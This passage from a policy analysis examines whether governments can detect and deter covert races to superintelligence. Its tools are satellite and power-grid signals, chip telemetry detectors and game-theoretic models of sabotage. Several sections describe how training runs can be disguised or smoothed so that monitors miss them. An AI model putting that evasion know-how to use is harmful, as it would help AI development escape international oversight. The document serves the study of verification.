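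More sites also create more chances of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 20 per cent chance of finding each of twenty sites, and that finding one does not help it find another. The chance that it finds at least one is almost 99 per cent, but on average it finds only four. Destroying these would leave the developer with 80 per cent of its chips. A 10 MW site might also look like hundreds of ordinary data centres, so the rival could find it without realising that it belonged to a larger project. However, if one site led investigators to a shared supplier or network, they could quickly find the rest.

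### When the same result needs less computing

The example holds the amount of computing fixed, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less of it. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a result that takes 200 MW now will take about 22 MW in two years. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, the same result will take less than 6 MW, which is below the point where Clymer's program stopped recognising data centres.

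| Yearly reduction in compute | Power now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.8 | 200 MW | 111 MW | 62 MW |
| Factor of 3 | 200 MW | 67 MW | 22 MW |
| Factor of 6 | 200 MW | 33 MW | 6 MW |

The slowest rate in the table comes from the uncertainty in past measurements. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models of the previous decade or so, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time was five to fourteen months, equivalent to yearly factors of about 5.3 to 1.8. A yearly factor of 6 is therefore somewhat above that range.

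The future rate could be higher or lower. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and from giving models more time to work on each problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the past gain came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. If they are right, a small project would benefit less than the average rate suggests. But AI systems now do part of the research, which could speed up the discovery of new methods.

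Better chips also reduce the footprint. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while the power for its computing equipment rises only from 237 to 395 MW. Power per H100-equivalent would fall by almost two-thirds. A state that could buy or make the newest chips would get this saving on top of any from better methods, but one that relied on older or smuggled chips would get less of it.

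These savings do not necessarily make a bid for dominance easier to hide, because a rival working openly can apply them to far more chips. If the largest open run uses 3.5 gigawatts in two years' time, a secret 22 MW project that only matches today's best model will be far behind. To get ahead, the secret project would need better methods than its rivals, or enough chips to be noticeable. A state that mainly feared losing its place in the balance of power could therefore tolerate some small hidden projects.

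The danger of losing control of an AI depends on what the AI can do rather than on whether somebody else has a better one. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability will keep falling, so if a certain level is dangerous in itself, more governments and companies will be able to reach it at sites that outsiders cannot find. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes finding hidden capacity the part of enforcement most likely to fail first.

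### The prospects for different projects

The largest projects of 2026 are easy to find. A site drawing hundreds of megawatts takes a year or more to build and needs conspicuous cooling and power equipment. Commercial analysts can locate such a site and estimate its capacity with moderate error, and a major intelligence service should be able to do at least as well, including in China. If superintelligence requires a project on this scale, a rival will know which buildings could produce it but may not know which are training models and which are serving customers.

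It is much less certain that a covert project of about 50,000 chips would be found. If the state used a new data centre of ordinary design, analysts would have a good chance of finding it from images alone. If it converted an industrial site or divided the chips among many buildings, analysts would depend more on human sources, intercepted messages and mistakes by the people involved. Enough chips are untraced that neither Washington nor Beijing could confidently rule out such a project. A government that searched and found nothing could be somewhat reassured, but less than if treaty inspectors could enter the buildings and count the chips.

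In later years, detection depends largely on how fast the computing needed for a dangerous result falls. If it falls by a factor of 1.8 a year, the 200 MW run would still need 62 MW after two years, and current methods would probably find it unless its owner had made some effort to hide it. If it falls by a factor of 6 a year, the same run could fit into a site that resembles thousands of others. A recursion might still need many chips to run its AI researchers. If there were 100,000 of them and each used one H100 on average, which is only a guess, running them would take about 140 MW. More efficient models and chips would reduce that figure too, so a threat that relies on finding the building may work for only a few years.

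## Whether outside signals show what the computing is for

Suppose a government has found a rival's data centre and knows roughly how many chips it holds. To decide whether the site is dangerous, it would also want to know whether the chips are busy, whether they are training a model or serving users, what kind of model is in training, and what the owner plans to do with it. Outside signals show fairly well whether the chips are busy, but they reveal almost nothing about the owner's plans.

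### Whether the site is busy

A chip draws much more power when it is working than when it is idle. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that chips run close to their maximum rated power during the calculation-heavy phases of training. A government with grid records or regular thermal images could therefore tell a busy data centre from an idle one.

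An outside observer would find it harder to tell how much useful work the chips had done. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its cooling systems need more power in summer, at times more than the planners had allowed, so the site's total consumption depends partly on the weather. Meta also runs a program that gives the chips pointless arithmetic whenever their real work pauses. This can draw almost 800 watts per chip, so a chip doing no real work could appear about four-fifths busy from its power use.

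Energy use therefore sets an upper limit on a site's computing. A site that drew 200 MW for 100 days could have completed the training run in the previous section's example, or it could have been used the whole time to answer customers' questions.

### Why large training runs make power rise and fall

Pre-training makes a building's power draw rise and fall in a rhythm that is usually absent when the chips are serving users. All the chips pause after each batch to pool their corrections to the weights, and none can start the next batch until the slowest has finished the last one, so thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. Each chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating and may fall close to its idle level during the pause.

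When a data centre serves users, separate groups of chips handle separate requests, and one group's peaks often coincide with another's lulls. If 10,000 groups each vary by 1 kilowatt, the building's power varies by 10 megawatts when they move together, but typically by only about 100 kilowatts when they move independently, because their combined variation then grows with the square root of the number of groups.

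Choukse and colleagues publish power readings from a large production job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, and they say a single data centre's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. In the recorded trace used in their tests, the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds.

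Training pauses for longer when the system saves a copy of the model. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that chips drew steady power during pre-training, apart from a brief drop at each save. Either that run had no strong pulse at each step or the instruments were too slow to catch it, so analysts should not expect every training run to look like the one Choukse and colleagues recorded.

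Few such measurements are public. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of the field, notes that nobody can confirm the signatures of real facilities without their owners' data. Some researchers also simplify the contrast between training and inference. The model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) leaves out inference on the grounds that it is intermittent and small in scale, and runs on separate, low-power equipment. Meta's data centre does not fit that description, because it can use the same chips for training and inference.

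### How well a program can recognise training

Researchers have begun to test whether software can recognise training from physical signals. It does very well with signals measured close to the chip, but there is much less evidence that it works with signals measured further away.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory in use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the harmless work. Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises,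 which were new to the program.

The operator's own software supplies these readings, so a dishonest operator could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models doing inference and several kinds of training, and of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the brief weight update, which never happens in inference.

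They then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. A version of the program that had learned from the other disguises detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule for detecting the weight update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer in a race would lose a lot of time by using them.

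In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing the work its operator had declared, then had a program flag anything that looked different. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the program can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it with no sign that anything is wrong.

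All three experiments needed access to the chips or the cables beside them, and two used only one chip. Their accuracy figures are relevant to an inspector inside the building, but not to a government relying on satellites.

A meter on the main supply to a site comes closer to an outside signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program for such a meter. The program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power pulses at each frequency. It then looks for a pulse that stands out in successive pieces, allowing the frequency to drift a little because training speeds up and slows down as machines overheat or recover.

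The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, at a setting that raised false alarms in 1 per cent of the periods when the site was mainly serving users. It detected training even when this made up only a fifth of the computing load. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the program caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

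These detection rates come from simulated data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real site. They also point out that their program detects a regular rhythm, whatever the cause. A chip's power controls can produce one, and so can inference when an operator runs a large batch of test questions through a model.

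The meter must also take at least two readings a second. With one reading every two seconds, the program did no better than chance. Grid operators' ordinary control systems usually record a site's load every few seconds, which is too slow to follow a pulse that comes about once a second, though it might catch longer dips. Faster instruments exist, but a foreign government would have to obtain the rival utility's data or place its own equipment on the rival's grid.

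*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when one training job runs at several campuses, their power use rises and falls together. An analyst with those data could perhaps use this pattern to connect sites that otherwise look unrelated. This would work less well with the methods that let distant sites train alone for hundreds of batches, because those sites no longer need to stay synchronized.

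### Why the rhythm may disappear

Operators have good reasons to remove the pulse even if they have nothing to hide. Large swings in demand can damage a power station's turbine shafts if they match the shafts' natural frequency of vibration, and can make the voltage unsteady for other customers. Utilities have begun to limit these swings. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the American utility Southern Company allows a site's power to vary by at most 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. The job that Jensen and colleagues describe swings by 28 MW and could well exceed that limit.

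To comply, an operator can give the chips dummy work during pauses, set a minimum power level for them or install batteries beside the racks. Ardestani and colleagues report that dummy work completely removed the training pulses from a large Meta cluster and reduced performance by less than 3 per cent. Jensen and colleagues built a small prototype that uses batteries and other electrical equipment to spread a sudden 80 per cent drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds.

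A steady supply current is therefore consistent with either inference or a training run at a site that smooths its power draw. It would be unreasonable to treat smoothing as a sign that the site is hiding a training run, since the utility may have required it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a second meter between the batteries and the chips could recover the signal, but somebody would have to install it inside the site.

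Smoothing a site's power draw affects its rhythm much more than its total, so the site still looks busy. Heat can't replace the lost signal, because the cooling system and the building warm and cool too slowly to follow a one-second pulse.

### Network traffic and purchases

A government might also watch the traffic leaving a site to find out whether it has customers. At Meta's data centre, each chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection for exchanging data with other chips and a 200-gigabit-per-second connection for general use. The heavy exchanges of pre-training stay on the first network, inside the site. Someone who tapped the outside cables would find users' requests and the replies, which are normally encrypted, but could check whether the volume rose and fell with the customers' waking hours.

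Low outside traffic at a busy site is evidence that it is working for its owner rather than for customers, but the evidence is weak because text takes up so little space. An answer of 1,000 words is only a few kilobytes, even if the chips worked for a minute to produce it. A model that spends an hour on a customer's programming job may send back only a few pages of code. Traffic becomes a worse guide to the amount of work as customers hand over longer tasks.

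Purchases show what an operator could do with a site. Pre-training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, and at Meta's data centre the equipment for these links uses 8 to 9 per cent of the total power. An operator that bought only modest networking is probably not planning a large pre-training run there. But fast networking does not prove that the operator is planning one. Ardestani and colleagues designed the Meta site's power supply for pre-training because it is the most demanding job, but they expected that the cluster might also do inference.

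*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests recognising frontier training by the number of chips, their steady use near peak speed and how they communicate with each other. An outsider can estimate the number of chips and how busy they are, but the communication pattern is visible only on the internal network.

| Outside signal | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
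|---|---|---|
| High, steady power and heat | The chips are busy | Ordinary customers, or dummy work during pauses |
| Power that pulses about once a second | A large synchronised training run | Batches of test questions, other repetitive computing or a chip's power controls |
| High power but little outside traffic | Work for the owner, such as training | Customers with long tasks and short answers |
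| Regular bursts of data between sites | One training run at several sites | Backups, or delivery of finished models |
| Purchases of very fast internal networking | The site can do pre-training | An operator that wants to keep its options open |

### When training consists mostly of inference

The experiments above were designed to tell whether a chip is doing training or inference. That distinction matters less as developers rely more on RL, because the model has to produce a great many attempts by inference before it can be trained on them.

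By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per weight to generate a token, which is called inference, and six to train on it. If the developer trains once on every attempt the model generates, inference accounts for a quarter of the calculation. If the developer discards three attempts out of four because the problems were too easy or too hard for the model to learn from, inference accounts for 57 per cent. Chips also tend to be less efficient at inference than at training, because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. If they are a third as efficient, and the developer discards the same share of attempts, inference takes up 80 per cent of their time. The discard rate and the efficiency are invented, but they show how a training run can consist mostly of inference.

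Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training runs. A chip that only generates attempts never updates the weights, so a probe on its cable would probably indicate inference, correctly for that chip. The chips that update the weights may be a small part of the site or in another building. Groups of chips can also generate attempts without synchronising, which removes the rhythm that the facility meter depends on. Kimpson and colleagues say their method covers only synchronised training.

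*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. If so, it would also be an unreliable trigger for sabotage.

### Automated research as everyday computing

AI-assisted research is even harder to recognise, because the chips do the same work whether a model is writing code for its developer or for a customer. The models' experiments are mostly small training runs, which would not stand out either. In their simulation, Kimpson and colleagues assume that a data centre runs eight minor training jobs in the background, whatever its main work is.

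The guess in the previous section was that 100,000 AI researchers might draw about 140 MW. From outside, they would look much like a popular programming assistant of the same size. The important differences are who sets the tasks and how closely people check the work, and a government would need the company's records to learn either.

Anthropic published a summary of such records in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the company was assessing itself with help from the systems under assessment. Another company might define "lead" differently and get a very different figure for similar work.

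Even if the estimate is accurate, it does not show how close Anthropic is to MAIM's red line. Fully autonomous research would presumably mean that AI leads 100 per cent of the work without supervision. But research might become dangerously fast well before that, or AI might lead nearly all the routine work while people still make the most important decisions. To enforce the line, a government would have to choose a percentage, get its rival to accept how it is defined and find out the rival's percentage.

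The share rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. A rival watching Anthropic's data centres during that time could have attributed any growth in their power use to growth in business. Rivals know about the change because Anthropic chose to publish it.

### What the model will be able to do

Outside signals reveal even less about the kind of model in training. A government that knew the site's power draw and the length of the run could estimate the maximum computing used, but could not tell which data or methods the developer used. The timing of rises and falls in power draw is not enough to determine the model's size, because it also depends on the hardware, the batch size and how the developer divides the work between chips.

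Access to the developer's records would not remove all of this uncertainty. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 said that the company had predicted the finished model's average error on text from much smaller training runs, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. Abecassis raised the same difficulty in his essay for MIRI. A foreign government could therefore steal a full record of a training run and still not know whether the resulting model would be dangerous.

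The purpose of a training run may also be uncertain, because the same model can write commercial software and look for weaknesses in a rival's networks. The owner may not decide how to use the model until training is over.

### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It performed about as well as some of the best American models on maths and programming. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as were many leading American developers, according to a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cited by Arnold in AI Frontiers. According to the report, this suggested that the intelligence agencies had not looked closely enough to give a warning. Investors were surprised too, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in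 a day.

Much of the relevant information was already public. In August 2024 DeepSeek described a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips. In November it released a preview of its reasoning model, and in late December it published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report. Analysts who had read these publications carefully would have had good reason to expect something like R1. Outsiders seem mainly to have failed to recognise what the information meant.

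Many people also misunderstood the cost. The V3 report put the final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This excluded salaries and, as the report said, earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the further training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000, not counting the cost of V3. A reader who took either figure for the cost of the whole programme would have greatly underestimated its resources.

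Satellites would probably not have helped detect DeepSeek's training of V3, which used 2,048 chips for about two months. At the 1.4 kW per chip assumed earlier, the chips would have drawn about 3 MW, about as much as the largest site that Clymer's satellite program missed.

The surprise is limited evidence about a bid for superintelligence. R1 roughly matched existing models and did not give China a decisive lead. V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the example run, and a bid for dominance would probably need far more compute. But DeepSeek announced its work and explained its methods. A secret project would do neither, so foreign analysts would have to recognise its importance from much poorer evidence.

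### What spies and intruders could add

A human source, such as a researcher, may know which model is in training, how well it is doing and what the managers want it for, none of which a meter can show. An intruder in the company's network might read the schedule of computing jobs, the results of internal tests or an unpublished version of an index like Anthropic's. Such records are much more useful than another satellite image to a government that wants to enforce a red line on automated research.

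A hacker could also collect some inside signals remotely. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used are ordinary data on the operator's machines, and someone who copied them might recognise undisguised training. But an operator that suspected a hack could supply false readings, a risk Gargiulo and Kulp warn of with inspections.

Spying and physical signals are more useful together. Suppose a source reports that a large pre-training run began on Monday. A sharp rise in the site's power use that day would make the report more believable, while thermal images showing that the building is still cold would give the government reason to doubt its source. The rise in power would not prove that the source was right about the purpose, since it could have an ordinary commercial cause. But an operator would find it harder to mislead the source and disguise the physical signals than to do only one.

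Few employees know the whole of a large project, and their reports may take weeks to arrive. Access can end when an employee changes jobs or the company patches its software. Governments also have to interpret the reports, and honest employees of the same company may disagree about how much of the research their models lead. A spy who copied Anthropic's 26 per cent figure in August 2026 would still have had to tell his government whether it was alarming.

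The most informative kind of access, such as reading a company's job schedule, is also the most threatening, because an intruder who has it may also be able to interfere with the jobs. A company that discovers the intrusion therefore has to fear sabotage as well as the theft that worried Arnold, even if the intruder only wanted to confirm that the company's project was harmless.

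## How detection errors and delay change the decision to race or to strike

A government that relies on outside signals will raise some false alarms and miss some dangerous projects. A simple model can illustrate how common these errors can be before a threat of sabotage stops working as a deterrent. The model's numbers are invented, and they are useful for comparing situations but do not predict what any government would do.

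### The decision to race

Suppose a government is deciding whether to race to superintelligence, and a rival will try to sabotage any project it judges dangerous. The model uses five quantities:

- *d* is the chance that the rival judges the project dangerous if the government is racing.
- *f* is the chance that the rival judges it dangerous if the government is holding back.
- *s* is the chance that sabotage works.
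- *G* is what the government gains if it finishes.
- *L* is what it loses if the sabotage works.

If the government races, the rival detects and ruins the project with probability *ds*, and otherwise the government finishes. Racing is therefore worth (1 − *ds*)*G* − *dsL*. A government that holds back gains nothing, but a false alarm may still cost it *L*, so restraint is worth −*fsL*. The threat deters only if racing is worth less than restraint, which means that

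(1 − *ds*)*G* < (*d* − *f*)*sL*.

The left side is what the government can still hope to gain by racing, and the right side is the extra loss it risks by racing instead of holding back. If the two kinds of project look alike to the rival, *d* equals *f* and the right side is zero. The threat then gives the government no reason for restraint, however harsh the sabotage, because holding back does not make it safer.

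The table shows some examples with *G* = 10, *L* = 5 and *s* = 0.8.

| *d* | *f* | Expected gain from racing | Extra loss from racing | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 1.2 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0 | No |

In the second row, the rival detects nine races out of ten, but the threat still fails because the rival also attacks too many restrained projects. For the threat to work, *f* has to stay below 0.2 when *d* is 0.9, and *d* has to be above about 0.87 when *f* is 0.1. A government that had to judge a data centre by its power use and a few spies' reports would find it hard to be that accurate.

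Lower stakes would make deterrence easier. With *d* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.3, the threat would still deter if *G* were below about 2.3. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantage of having AGI first is easy to overstate, because great powers at war adapt to each other and even a perfect intelligence would have little chance of an easy victory. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to race in secret.

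The rival could also raise *L*, but in the same case *L* would have to exceed about 22, more than four times the original figure. To reach that level, the rival would probably have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, and a government that held back would then lose more from each false alarm.

A restrained government can reduce *f* by avoiding anything that looks suspicious. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which the threat of sabotage alone leads countries to keep their own AI development at a low level, without any agreement. But this caution means giving up useful AI. In the first row of the table, halving *f* from 0.1 to 0.05 is worth only 0.2 to the government, so it would not give up much useful AI to do so. Where false alarms are common, it would have more reason to be cautious, provided its rival would notice the caution.

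### The decision to strike

The government making the threat has to decide how far to trust an alarm, which depends on how common races are as well as on the quality of its intelligence. Suppose it watches 1,000 projects, of which 50 are real races. It detects a race with probability *d* = 0.9 and raises a false alarm for a harmless project with probability *f* = 0.1. It will then raise an alarm for 45 of the races and 95 of the 950 harmless projects. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, point to a real race.

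Suppose also that the government loses 100 if it fails to stop a race, and 20 whenever it strikes, whether or not the target is dangerous. If the chance of a real race is *P*, the average loss is 100*P* from waiting and 20 + 20*P* from striking, because sabotage fails one time in five. Striking therefore gives the smaller loss when *P* is above 25 per cent. The government will strike after an alarm, even though about two-thirds of its strikes hit harmless projects.

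With poorer intelligence (*d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3), an alarm raises the probability that the rival is racing only from 5 per cent to 9.5 per cent. The government would then do better not to strike, and a rival that understood this could race without expecting a strike.

The threat can also weaken as it deters more races. If just 1 per cent of projects were races, an alarm from the better intelligence would have only an 8 per cent chance of being correct. The government would have no reason to act on it, and some of its rivals might start racing again. So when detection is imperfect, the two sides cannot settle into a state where nobody races and every alarm leads to a strike.

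A government that is already convinced of its rival's bad intentions may strike no matter what its analysts report. The next table shows how likely the government must think a race is, before seeing any evidence, for striking to be the better choice.

| Quality of intelligence | It strikes after an alarm if its prior estimate is above | It strikes even without an alarm if its prior estimate is above |
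|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 | 3.6% | 75% |
| *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.3 | 14% | 37% |

The government never strikes below the lower figure in each row and always strikes above the higher one. Between the two, its decision depends on the evidence, so its rival can avoid an attack by holding back and not looking suspicious. Poor intelligence makes this range much narrower. With the weaker intelligence, a government that thought its rival was about as likely as not to be racing would attack even if the rival had given no sign of it.

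### How much evidence to require

A government can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence it requires. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) examines a related choice for a coalition whose members decide together whether to retaliate against an adversary. It compares decision rules by their chances of "true" and "false" retaliation, which have much the same role as *d* and *f*.

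Suppose two intelligence agencies assess each project independently, each with *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. If the government strikes only when both raise an alarm, *d* falls to 0.81 and *f* to 0.01. About 81 per cent of its strikes would then hit real races, but the threat would no longer quite deter racing, because a racing government could expect to gain 3.52 and lose only an extra 3.2.

If the government would strike on an alarm from either agency, the detection rate *d* rises to 0.99 and the false-alarm rate *f* to 0.19. This threat would deter the rival if the rival believed it, but only 22 per cent of the alarms would be real. That is below the 25 per cent needed to make a strike worthwhile, so the government would not want to carry out its threat.

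In practice the agencies would share some sources, so a second alarm would add less evidence than it does here, and none if both agencies had relied on the same mistaken informant.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out retaliation, repetition and bluff. Retaliation would add to the government's losses from a strike. If those losses were 40 instead of 20, the government would need to be 50 per cent sure of a real race before striking, and if they were 80 or more, it would never gain by striking.

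If the government lost only 4 by sabotaging a project, it would strike too readily, acting whenever it thought the chance of a real race was above 5 per cent. Even the weak alarm, which implies a 9.5 per cent chance, would be enough, and about nine out of ten projects sabotaged in response to it would be harmless. Covert sabotage makes the threat more credible, but it also gives projects less reason to believe that restraint will spare them.

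Governments that face each other for years can learn each other's ordinary behaviour and build a reputation for leaving restrained projects alone. But a government that is sabotaged after holding back may decide not to hold back again. Bluffing makes all the estimates less reliable, since a government may threaten sabotage it does not intend to carry out, and a racing government can try to look like a restrained one.

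The model also treats *s* as fixed, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better security to make covert sabotage harder. If *s* fell to 0.5 and the stakes stayed the same, the threat would not deter racing even if the rival never misjudged a project, because the expected gain from racing would be 5 and the extra loss only 2.5.

### Warning time and the speed of a recursion

A detection that comes too late to act on counts as a missed one, so *d* depends on how long the dangerous activity lasts. For example, a rival might have a 10 per cent chance each week of recognising an ongoing intelligence recursion, and then need four weeks to confirm the finding, decide and act.

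| Length of the recursion | Weeks in which an alarm would be early enough | Chance of an alarm in time |
|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 48 | 99% |
| 26 weeks | 22 | 90% |
| 13 weeks | 9 | 61% |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 19% |
| 4 weeks or less | 0 | 0% |

With the stakes used above and *f* at 0.1, the threat would deter only if the recursion lasted about 24 weeks or more. Better intelligence would lower this minimum but would not shorten the four weeks needed to respond.

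There is little evidence about how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja do not name the projections behind their figure of months to years. They say Abecassis thinks it could take days to weeks, but his essay for MIRI gives no figure.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought made a more explicit estimate by modelling how quickly software could improve once AI had automated AI research. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would take less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. Their inputs are partly guesses, and nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress separate automated research from superintelligence. If the gap is three years, their estimate suggests that crossing it would probably take less than a year, but not that it would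 take only days.

A very fast recursion would also face practical obstacles. Pre-training a large model takes weeks or months, and 100,000 AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. To reach superintelligence within days, they would probably have to improve existing models rather than train new ones from scratch. This is possible, but the requirement makes the shortest projections less likely than the others.

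A rival could gain time by watching for preparations, such as a steady rise in the share of research that AI leads. But many companies will automate some of their research without starting a recursion, so an earlier alarm would more often be false. A government that expects a recursion to take years can wait for stronger evidence, whereas one that expects it to take weeks would have to act on signs that ordinary companies also show.

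Even so, a government in the model has more reason to wait than the earlier discussion of hair-triggers might suggest. Suppose it has received the alarm that is right 32 per cent of the time, and can get a second, equally good report from an independent source. Striking at once has an expected loss of about 26. If the project cannot finish before the second report arrives, waiting has an expected loss of only about 16, because the report will usually clear a harmless project. Striking at once is better only if the government thinks a real race would have at least a 59 per cent chance of finishing before the second report arrives.

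This result depends on the second report being informative. If every later report will be as ambiguous as the last, waiting takes time without reducing the number of mistakes. The result also requires that the government can still strike later, which may not be true if the rival is building defences or might attack first.

### Research on preventive war

In "Known Unknowns" (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study a similar problem with weapons programmes. In their model, a state can invest in a new military capability, and a rival may attack to stop it. If the rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of war deters the state from investing and peace prevails. If the investment may stay hidden, the state is tempted to finish before anyone notices, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

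Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. The small model shows one way this can happen. If *s* is 0.5, the threatening government must be 40 per cent sure of a real race before it strikes, so an alarm that leaves it 32 per cent sure is not enough. If *s* rises to 0.8, it needs to be only 25 per cent sure, so it strikes after the same alarm. Better means of sabotage can therefore lead to more attacks on harmless projects unless intelligence also improves.

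In "A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War" (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that can work towards nuclear weapons over time while another state observes its efforts and progress imperfectly. The observer has little reason to start a war while success seems far off, so its decision depends heavily on how close it thinks the programme is. That would be particularly hard to estimate for AI, since even developers cannot reliably predict their next model's abilities.

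Ambiguity can also help the suspected state. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2008) analyse a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections to keep a big power guessing. They find that this doubt can substitute for the weapons, which reduces the small power's incentive to build them. Here the ambiguity is about what the target has, whereas MAIM's supporters argue that a vague threat against the target can deter.

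The finding applies only partly to AI. A big power might avoid attacking a state that already has a terrible weapon, but an AI project that may be close to finishing does not protect its owner in the same way and gives a frightened rival a reason to attack sooner. A lagging state might still encourage rumours that it had already finished a powerful AI system, hoping that others would treat it more carefully. Doing so would raise its *f* in the small model.

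Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply thinking about preventive war to AGI. They identify the conditions that make such a war more or less likely and consider three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

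This is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on the threat that a state will attack to prevent a monopoly. If such attacks are unlikely, a racing government has less to fear than in the model, because its rival may detect the project and still do nothing. The greater danger would come after one country reached AGI and began to worry about those close behind it. That country might also find sabotage easier, because its AI could help find weaknesses in other projects. The conclusion rests on reasoning about scenarios, since no country has yet had a monopoly on AGI.

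### Models of the race itself

Several other studies examine whether countries would choose to race in the first place. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by neglecting safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. That country receives a benefit, *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c*, which represents the catastrophic risks that haste creates.

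If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff, minus the cost *c*. The table uses invented values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, so accelerating alone adds 1.6 before subtracting *c*.

| A country's payoff | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Only the rival accelerates |
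|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk, *c* = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Higher risk, *c* = 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 |

When *c* is 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had. When *c* is 2, accelerating alone is a mistake, and two countries that trust each other can both hold back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because the rival's acceleration will harm it either way.

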